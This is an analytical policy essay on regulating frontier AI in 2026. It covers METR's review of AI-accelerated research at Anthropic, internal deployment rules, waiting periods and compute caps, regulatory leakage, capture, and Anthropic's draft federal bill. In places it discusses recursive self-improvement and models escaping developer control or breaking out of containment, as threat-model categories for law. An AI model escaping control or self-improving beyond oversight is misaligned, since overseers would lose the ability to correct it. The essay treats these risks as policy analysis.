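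The best evidence on internal use comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company gave it information about training runs and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's full range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but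 called that number very uncertain.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

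The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That account is hard to sustain when the unreleased models are included. Their inclusion is also why METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

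Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it reported publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the confidential version of the same report the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

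Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the danger that the review was meant to measure. But it supports giving the details to a regulator in confidence, rather than only to a reviewer that Anthropic invited.

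### Whether regulation caused the holding back

None of these cases shows a law causing a company to keep a model in-house instead of releasing it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and Anthropic invited METR in. The American and EU laws then in force did not require approval for release. The closest case of government action was the federal order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026, but those models were already available. The companies also had a strong reason of their own to use unreleased models, because they sped up research.

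A company that chooses to delay release can widen the gap between itself and the public, just as a law might. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports, and it also postponed the full internal deployment of one. Releases had not stopped altogether, since Anthropic brought out Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Pausing release alone increases the wait *d*, and with it the company's lead over the public. Postponing internal use as well limits how much that lead grows, because the model cannot speed up research while nobody uses it.

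To show that regulation shifts models from public release to internal use, a researcher would need to compare the time between the end of training and release for many models, before and after a legal duty took effect. Companies rarely publish the date when training ended. Even with the dates, the researcher would have to separate the law's effect from that of AI's rising value in research, which gives companies more reason to begin internal use early regardless of the law.

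The objection is strongest against a heavy rule that begins only at release. A licence for training would apply before anyone inside the company could use the finished model, so keeping the model off the market would not avoid it. How far a rule leads companies to keep models for internal use therefore depends first on when its duties begin, and then on how heavy they are. A training licence could still have other side effects, since it could slow useful research and would give developers more reason to leave the country.

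### Rules that begin before release

California should already be able to tell from SB 53's quarterly summaries whether a large developer thinks the catastrophic risk from its internal models has risen. The summaries need not include the test results behind that judgment, and the two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much can depend on the wording. Kwon and Casper found nothing in the statute that would let officials verify the summaries, although Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies verify it. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which Random Lengths News describes as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety.

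A company may also write one document for the regulator and another for itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He worries that a less willing company could meet a reporting requirement without revealing much.

More specific questions would make that harder. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the capabilities, use and safeguards of their internal models, and about the rules for staff. A company would state, for example, how long its models work without human direction, what share of the changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much of the computing power it uses to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work. These answers would have given outsiders early signs of the acceleration that METR found. Charnock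 and colleagues also propose reporting benchmark scores for each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, but they concede that the best-known tests may soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models.

They would publish only general or redacted answers and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. In the METR review, for example, METR learned far more than the public had known, but the public had to take its judgment largely on trust. Under the California recommendations of November 2026, state officials would at least see the evaluators' unredacted findings, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast.

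Under the same recommendations, companies would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The reports would show a shift towards automation as it happened, even if no company released a new model. They would not show how much the research achieved, since a better model gets more done with the same computing power.

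A cap on the share of chips a company may use for automated research also loosens as the company grows. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for this research, and if it doubled its stock it could use 400,000. A fixed limit on computing power would not loosen as the company grew, but better algorithms would still let each chip do more research, so officials would have to revise either kind of limit.

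None of this is law. Wiblin points out that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the recommendations but did not mention the cap when he listed the parts he liked. A law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, which would be too late if full recursive self-improvement became possible in the summer of 2027, as Wiblin thinks it could. Lawmakers could make the law take effect on signature with a two-thirds vote, or pass it in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session.

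Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period instead of a limit on computing power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and the government could block either activity. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

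Researchers can carry on with the previous model during such a wait, which limits its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The proposal itself applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps. Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain and favours a longer period.

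Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days of delay, even if all other progress stopped during each one.

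A waiting period alone would reveal almost nothing to the public. Someone would have to record when training ended and inspect what staff did with the model afterwards. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone sets the dates and decides which projects count as capability research. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check both if they had the access he describes. Zvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

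### Defining AI research

A cap or a waiting period will fail if companies can escape it by giving the same work another name. Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that much AI research amounts to software engineering, such as making complex systems run more efficiently. An AI agent that makes a chatbot cheaper to run for customers may also make the company's next experiments cheaper. Amodei likewise treats self-improvement as a spectrum that begins with routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. A definition based on a team's name or a project's stated purpose would therefore be easy to evade.

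Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the tasks it performs. Their list of "privileged tasks" includes machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluations, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. A company could not avoid the definition by calling a project safety research, or by selling the model to a few customers, as it might under the more common definition, which covers only models used exclusively inside the developer. A definition this broad suits a reporting duty, but a cap that used it would restrict the safety research that the cap's supporters want more of.

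Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the system for important work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions are closely tied to the risk, but officials would depend on the company for the answers. A limit on the total computing power that an internal model uses would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

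The think tank IFP proposes that regulators specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. Above the threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into spreading existing capabilities or making automated research safer. Safety research is again hard to label, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same problem because it exempts safety and security work.

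To reduce relabelling, the law could count any AI-run task whose code, data or findings go into the training of a later frontier model, whichever team ordered it. Companies would also have to account for all their computing power, so that work missing from one category had to appear in another. An evaluator could check the amount reported for customers against billing records, which would make research hard to hide in that category. Research presented as safety work would be harder to detect, so the evaluator would need to read samples of the logs, and the law could exempt a project from the cap only after such a check.

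All of this depends on people who can recognise a false label and are free to report it. The news outlet CalMatters reports that the California recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, whose cooperation they need for future work. One recommendation is therefore that California consider having state officials assign the evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors.

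## From regulated places to other places

Heavy regulation in one place can also push frontier AI work to another country or state. Climate policy economists call this kind of shift leakage. For example, a cement plant closes under a carbon tax, and a plant in an untaxed country increases its output.

### How leakage reduces a rule's benefit

If *L* is the leakage rate and *k* is the relative danger of displaced work, the net reduction in danger is proportional to 1 − *L* × *k*. In the earlier example, where the rule prevents 100 risky training runs at home and adds 30 abroad, the net reduction falls from 70 runs to the equivalent of 40 if *k* is 2. The rule increases total danger once *L* × *k* exceeds 1, which in this example happens when *k* is more than about 3.3.

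A developer that leaves to avoid safety tests will probably run fewer of them, which raises *k*. But if it can get fewer chips in its new location, its models will be weaker, and *k* may fall below 1.

Only work that the rule causes counts towards *L*. A company may move its own projects, or foreign rivals may expand to serve customers it has lost. A domestic ban could also free up chips for foreign laboratories to buy, unless the government restricts exports. A training run that a Chinese company would have done anyway adds nothing to *L*, however dangerous it is, so foreign progress in general is not evidence of leakage.

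Nobody knows *L* for frontier AI. There is no licence or cap to observe yet, and there seems to be no published estimate based on the lighter laws.

### A ban that leaves the regulator powerless

A 2023 post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, makes the objection through short fictional stories. In one, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the United States government into shutting down OpenAI, Anthropic and the other laboratories. It also forbids anyone to connect more than a handful of H100s, the leading AI chips of the time. India, China and a few other countries keep developing AI. Some American researchers emigrate to India and Australia, which the United States can't pressure because it needs their help against China.

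Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it would have been without the ban. The work is spread over more countries, and those countries care less about safety. The United States has also lost influence by giving up the most important technology of the decade. In the formula, *L* has risen to about 1 and *k* is above 1. The formula leaves out the loss of influence, which could matter even if the ban reduced total danger, because a government with no frontier companies has nobody to regulate and less to offer in negotiations.

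The author presents the stories as archetypes and does not consider this exact sequence particularly likely. It depends on other countries getting enough chips to rebuild the industry, although a government frightened enough to close its own laboratories might also stop exporting chips. The delay is also worthless in this story, because American safety researchers spend those years on low-power systems and learn almost nothing that applies to the later ones. If some of their work did apply to later systems, or if governments used the time to agree on common rules, the ban would have achieved something.

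The law in the story is also about as strict as a law can be. If it instead required a licence that most applicants eventually received, researchers would have much less reason to emigrate.

### Catching up during a pause

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

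The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against an AI pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which distinguishes the pause that advocates would design from the one that governments would probably adopt. She expects a real pause to leave out important countries, since each could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. She also expects illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to rent computing power abroad, and the least cautious researchers to join foreign laboratories, often by working remotely. In her view, governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead while they had the chance.

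As those countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume quickly. Belrose also expects chip development to continue during a pause. She estimates that the price-performance of graphics chips doubles every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times better after ten years. Developers could use all that improvement at once when the pause ended, and AI might then advance faster than anyone could manage.

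If a rival keeps working exactly as before while the leader stops, the rival catches up even though leakage, *L*, is zero. Belrose assumes that progress outside the pausing countries would continue "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace", so the pause in her scenario does slow AI down. She objects to who would be ahead by the end of it and to how suddenly development would resume.

David Manheim, another participant, called this a straw man. He had not proposed an immediate pause, and he agreed that a halt by one country would favour the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to begin monitoring computing power, enforce existing law against AI systems, and commit to building an international regime that could stop dangerous models. Belrose replied that the international agreement would probably never come, and governments would then have to pause with too few partners or give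 up the idea. They agreed about the harm of a purely national pause but disagreed about whether national rules could lead to international ones.

### The lead over China

The length of the American lead limits how long the United States could pause alone before China caught up. If a rival is *g* months behind and, during the pause, advances at a fraction *s* of its earlier pace, it catches up after *g* ÷ *s* months.

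Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. This gives a rough value for *g*, because Chinese companies make the best open models and American companies make the best closed ones. A Chinese developer would then catch up in four months at full pace, or eight at half pace. Private benchmarks suggested a longer gap, which would nearly double both figures. For cyber capabilities, Epoch later estimated a gap of six to seven months, which would take 12 to 14 months to close at half pace.

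The real lead could be longer, because American companies use models they haven't released, or shorter, because Chinese companies may be holding back strong models too. The value of *s* is even less certain. Chinese developers would slow down to the extent that they now learn from American methods and models, but their government might see an opportunity and give them more money and chips.

Anthropic adopted a form of the catch-up argument in February 2026. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

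The argument is stronger for a company than for a country. A company that pauses alone falls behind every rival, at home and abroad. A national law would stop all the domestic companies together, so they would fall behind only foreign rivals. A company that won't pause alone may therefore have good reason to support a law that binds its competitors. Anthropic's condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest incentive to neglect safety.

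### Products that arrive late in Europe

The EU offers the clearest evidence of how companies respond to stricter rules, although it concerns finished products that companies have held back there. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* reported in October 2026 that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had launched in the United States but were largely unavailable in the EU.

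Apple had announced the Siri delay in June. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to treat rivals equally. Apple said the European Commission's reading of the Act would force it to give any rival assistant access to users' private data, and control over their other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had offered to build an intermediary that would let other assistants use the same features safely, and to phase this in over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

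The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account in Newsday (2026). He said that nothing in the Act prevented the launch, that the decision was "Apple's only", and that the company had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. In June, The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) noted that this delay, unlike the first, had no end date. Apple and the Commission had still not agreed when Apple issued test versions of iOS 27.3, according to the German site iphone-ticker's *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*.

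European law probably did matter in this case, since iPhone owners in Britain were not excluded, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. But the case does not support the critics' argument, because the AI Act was probably not the obstacle. Apple still offered Siri AI on its Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU.

The cause of the dots delay is less clear. OpenAI launched the assistant in September and later extended it to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU, so the AI Act cannot fully explain the delay, though both have data-protection laws similar to the EU's. An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, also reached the EU late. OpenAI extended it to Britain and several other countries in February 2025, but not to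 the EU. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that Europeans could use it by 13 March.

China has delayed American products for longer. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in the United States in autumn 2024 but won Chinese approval only in July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026). A developer trial began in November, with public access due in December. Providers of AI services in China must register with the internet regulator and face requirements to process data inside the country. Work that moved to China would therefore not escape regulation, but rules for services are weak evidence of how carefully a Chinese laboratory trains its models.

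Customers lose out when a product launches late, though the delay may also spare them some harm. The delay isn't leakage, because people in the EU use the product less and nobody elsewhere uses it more as a result. It also doesn't make development safer, since the company builds the same system in the same place. There seems to be no clear public case of a frontier developer moving its research abroad to escape an AI law. But current laws have given developers little reason to move, so this is only weak evidence about how they would respond to a licence or a cap.

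### Laws that apply wherever a company is based

A government can reduce leakage by basing its rules on where a model is sold instead of where it is developed. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply as long as it sold the model in the EU.

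This works as long as the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying. Rules about a product's features are fairly easy to handle because the company can remove a feature in one region, as Apple did. Rules about training are harder to confine because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. It must follow the training rules of its strictest important market everywhere, build a separate model for that market, or stop selling there. The European delays show that companies will sometimes give up part of a large market, at least for a while. But Apple only gave up one assistant on some of its devices and kept selling the devices, a much smaller sacrifice than leaving Europe.

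A government has much less power over a developer that doesn't need customers in its country. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already ban or restrict users in China, so the threat of losing Chinese customers would hardly affect them. An American rule would be similarly weak against a Chinese company that earns its money at home. A state laboratory may have no customers at all, and a publisher of open-weight models can have millions of users in a country where it has no office or bank account. Restricting market access therefore works better against the companies that critics expect to leave than against the rivals they expect to catch up.

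### Leaving California

Wiblin argues that frontier companies couldn't avoid new Californian rules by leaving, because none of them could move all its researchers out of the state within months. He adds that the state's laws can apply, within limits, to companies that only do business there. The rules he has in mind would have to be in place within nine months, and his first point is persuasive over that period.

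Over several years, a company can leave a regulated place without moving anyone, by hiring elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees in California, grows by 50 percent a year, and makes all its new hires outside the state. After three years it has 3,375 employees, about 30 percent of them in California. Data centres take longer to build than offices, but a growing company builds new ones anyway and can choose where to put them. Companies would also have time to prepare before an ordinary law took effect. Many might still stay, because the researchers they want to hire and the investors they depend on are concentrated around San Francisco.

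Over the longer period, California would have to rely on Wiblin's second point. If its law covers every frontier developer that does business in the state, moving the researchers to Nevada does little to avoid it. But Wiblin says one of the most likely grounds for a lawsuit is the claim that California is regulating beyond its borders. If a court limited the law to work done inside the state, companies could avoid it by expanding elsewhere, and *L* would rise each year.

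A federal law would be harder to escape. A company that moved from San Francisco to Las Vegas would still be subject to it, and one that left the country would need visas for its staff and a new supply of chips and electricity. A state rule is therefore likely to push more AI development elsewhere than a federal rule with the same content, and both will push out more after five years than in the first year.

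### Chips and treaties

A country that attracts emigrating researchers still needs chips for them to use. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much displaced work Chinese laboratories could take on. That limit may loosen with time, because at the rate of improvement Belrose cites, the same money buys four times as much computing performance after five years. The illegal laboratories she describes would avoid the restrictions by renting computing power in a country that could still buy chips.

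Governments could deal with leakage more directly by adopting the same rules. Manheim cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT and START agreements between Washington and Moscow as evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. Gerald Monroe, a commenter in the same debate, objected that the great powers limited their arsenals only after building enormous ones, and that no country had given up a technology as useful as AI. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Manheim replied by citing the ban on CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. CFCs were profitable and widely used, but industry could replace them with more expensive substitutes. Frontier models have no comparable substitute, so the arms treaties are the closer precedent, and Monroe is right that those treaties came only after the arsenals had been built.

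Belrose would oppose a worldwide pause even if governments could agree on one. She estimates that a successful effort to impose one would carry a roughly 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny. She puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from failing to align AI with human values at 1 to 2 percent. Someone who thinks the risk from misaligned AI is much higher could accept her estimate for tyranny and still want the pause. The estimate for tyranny also depends on how governments would enforce the agreement. When Manheim asked whether she meant a world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections, she replied that enforcement would very likely require global governance.

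Under the START nuclear arms treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted missiles and warheads. Inspectors for an AI treaty would have a harder job, because a data centre training a frontier model can look much the same from outside as a data centre running one for customers.

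## Who controls later systems: incumbents, officials and the public

Belrose worries about what a world authority would do with the power to stop AI development. A national law raises the same worry on a smaller scale, because it gives someone power over AI systems that don't exist yet. Large companies could shape the rules and then be protected by them. Officials could gain discretion that legislatures and courts barely check. If Congress replaces state laws with a federal one, the states may be unable to respond when a later system turns out to be more dangerous than Congress expected.

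### How companies influence AI policy

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Suppose a weaker rule saves five AI companies $200 million each and costs 330 million residents about $3 each. The totals are almost equal, but every company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any resident has reason to write a letter. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who lack expertise ask experts for help, and many AI experts work for the companies those officials regulate.

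For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, industry influence over academic research in ten, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine. Influence over the media came up in seven, as did officials' deference to the industry's prestige.

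The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Critics of licensing usually fear the opposite, that rules will be so heavy that only incumbents can afford to comply. The interviews record what informed people believed in 2024 and can't establish whether lobbying changed any particular law. They suggest that critics who fear capture should worry about a lack of rules as well as heavy ones.

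Some recent spending supports the same conclusion. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections as part of a campaign against AI regulation, then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report that Zvi quotes. Anthropic's aims are harder to classify. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), and did so while asking for regulation.

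*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that technology companies are the main danger. It notes that they have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that AI threatens the income of many other well-organised groups, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. A central AI regulator would give these groups a single office to lobby. For example, a medical association could press the regulator to deny licences to models that give diagnoses, and call this a safety measure. The risk is greater if the regulator can consider every use of a model than if the law limits it to a few catastrophic dangers.

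Auditors also depend on the AI companies they evaluate. The "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described comes from needing the laboratories' cooperation, and money can add to it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote would let AI companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition would prevent companies from paying more for favorable results, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please companies that could hire them again.

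Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, criticised the draft for requiring evaluators to register with the government but not to hold a licence. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. California's expert panel recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Licensing would discourage the cheapest audits, but the state would need its own experts to judge the quality of audits.

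### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained the Anthropic draft in October 2026. According to Baker Botts' summary, it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that threatened a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. A catastrophe would mean over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones notes that this excludes other harms, such as AI-powered fraud. No other federal agency could suspend a model on its own.

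Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, found further conditions in the bill. The head of the agency would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to that judgment. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the bill does not tell it to consider the harm from not suspending. Calvin concluded that a court might find it harder to restrict a frontier model under the bill than under existing law.

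The bill revived an accusation that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made in October 2025, a year before the leak. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. The charge doesn't fit the draft well, because the draft would apply only to the largest developers and would override some of those state laws. A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and invites outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a competitor that does neither.

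Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, makes almost the reverse complaint, that the bill asks too little of AI companies, including Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against it than that the government might be unable to enforce rules against anyone. He finds that the draft has stronger transparency duties than the FRONTIER Act, but weaker enforcement and broader preemption. He also objects to the timing, because a Republican Congress was about to enter its last weeks and he expected the next Congress to be willing to pass something stronger.

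Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other laboratories had. He agreed that its powers to write detailed rules and shut systems down in an emergency were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. But he noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those two powers most easily, so someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit them.

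Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement that Zvi reproduces. He said the draft put the company's June policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. The damage threshold came from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. He wanted a court to act quickly on shutdowns but apply a meaningful standard, because the power is substantial and somebody could abuse it. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

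Zvi welcomed the provision on internal use as a big improvement but rejected the rest. He thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some AI accidents could be impossible to undo. Dario Amodei later replied directly to Calvin. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better but defended its wider record. He said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed, and that in June he had called for government power to block releases when that was still unpopular.

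The Hugging Face attack fell far short of the damage threshold of $1 billion or 50 injuries, and Zvi concludes that it would not have triggered the blocking power. That is probably right, but the draft's test covers the damage a model might do next, so a court could infer a large danger from a small attack. The court would need technical evidence to do so, and much of it would come from an evaluator that the developer had chosen and paid.

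### What the states would lose

The draft would override state rules on the public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One commentator whom Zvi quotes estimated it would replace nearly all of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said some existing state law was stronger than the draft, including on internal use, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered. Anthropic said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Its critics accept that principle but deny that the draft is a strong federal law.

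Calvin also found a provision that seems intended to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. On Calvin's reading, the bill could prevent such an order and would also block the shutdown power that California's panel recommended.

Cimino said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. That falls short of what Calvin wants, because a state could require a company to install an off switch but could not order the company to use it.

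Cimino defended preemption by comparing it with nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also displaces state law. But in both fields, a federal agency must approve a reactor before it operates or a device before it goes on sale. The states gave up power in exchange for this prior approval. Anthropic's draft does not include it, so the comparison would better suit a federal licensing law.

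A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI but left states free to regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, licensed auditors would have examined the largest developers every six months, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The freeze and the auditing duties would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

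An expiry date protects against a permanent mistake, but three years is a long time in AI. Three years before the draft appeared, the most capable model on the market was GPT-4. A state that saw a new danger in the first month of the freeze would have had to wait for it to end or persuade Congress to act. The federal duties would have expired with the freeze, so if Congress had deadlocked, the country could have been left with no federal rules and only the state laws that survived.

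The federal government can put pressure on states over their AI laws without passing a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration's efforts had since stalled in the courts.

Preemption also has a democratic justification. A law passed in Sacramento affects models that people use in Ohio, but Ohio voters have no say in it, whereas Congress represents both states. This argument supports a national minimum more strongly than a national maximum, because Ohioans lose little if California demands more safety than Congress does. The reported rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would set a minimum, since it would displace only weaker state laws.

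Both drafts combine preemption of state law with audits and disclosure, but not with a licence. Congress could pass a heavy law that left states free to go further, or a very light one that barred them from regulating. Heavy regulation therefore does not by itself require states to lose power, and that loss is a concession in a political bargain.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The clearest example of official discretion over a frontier model comes from export law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement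 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

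Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals of every country. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

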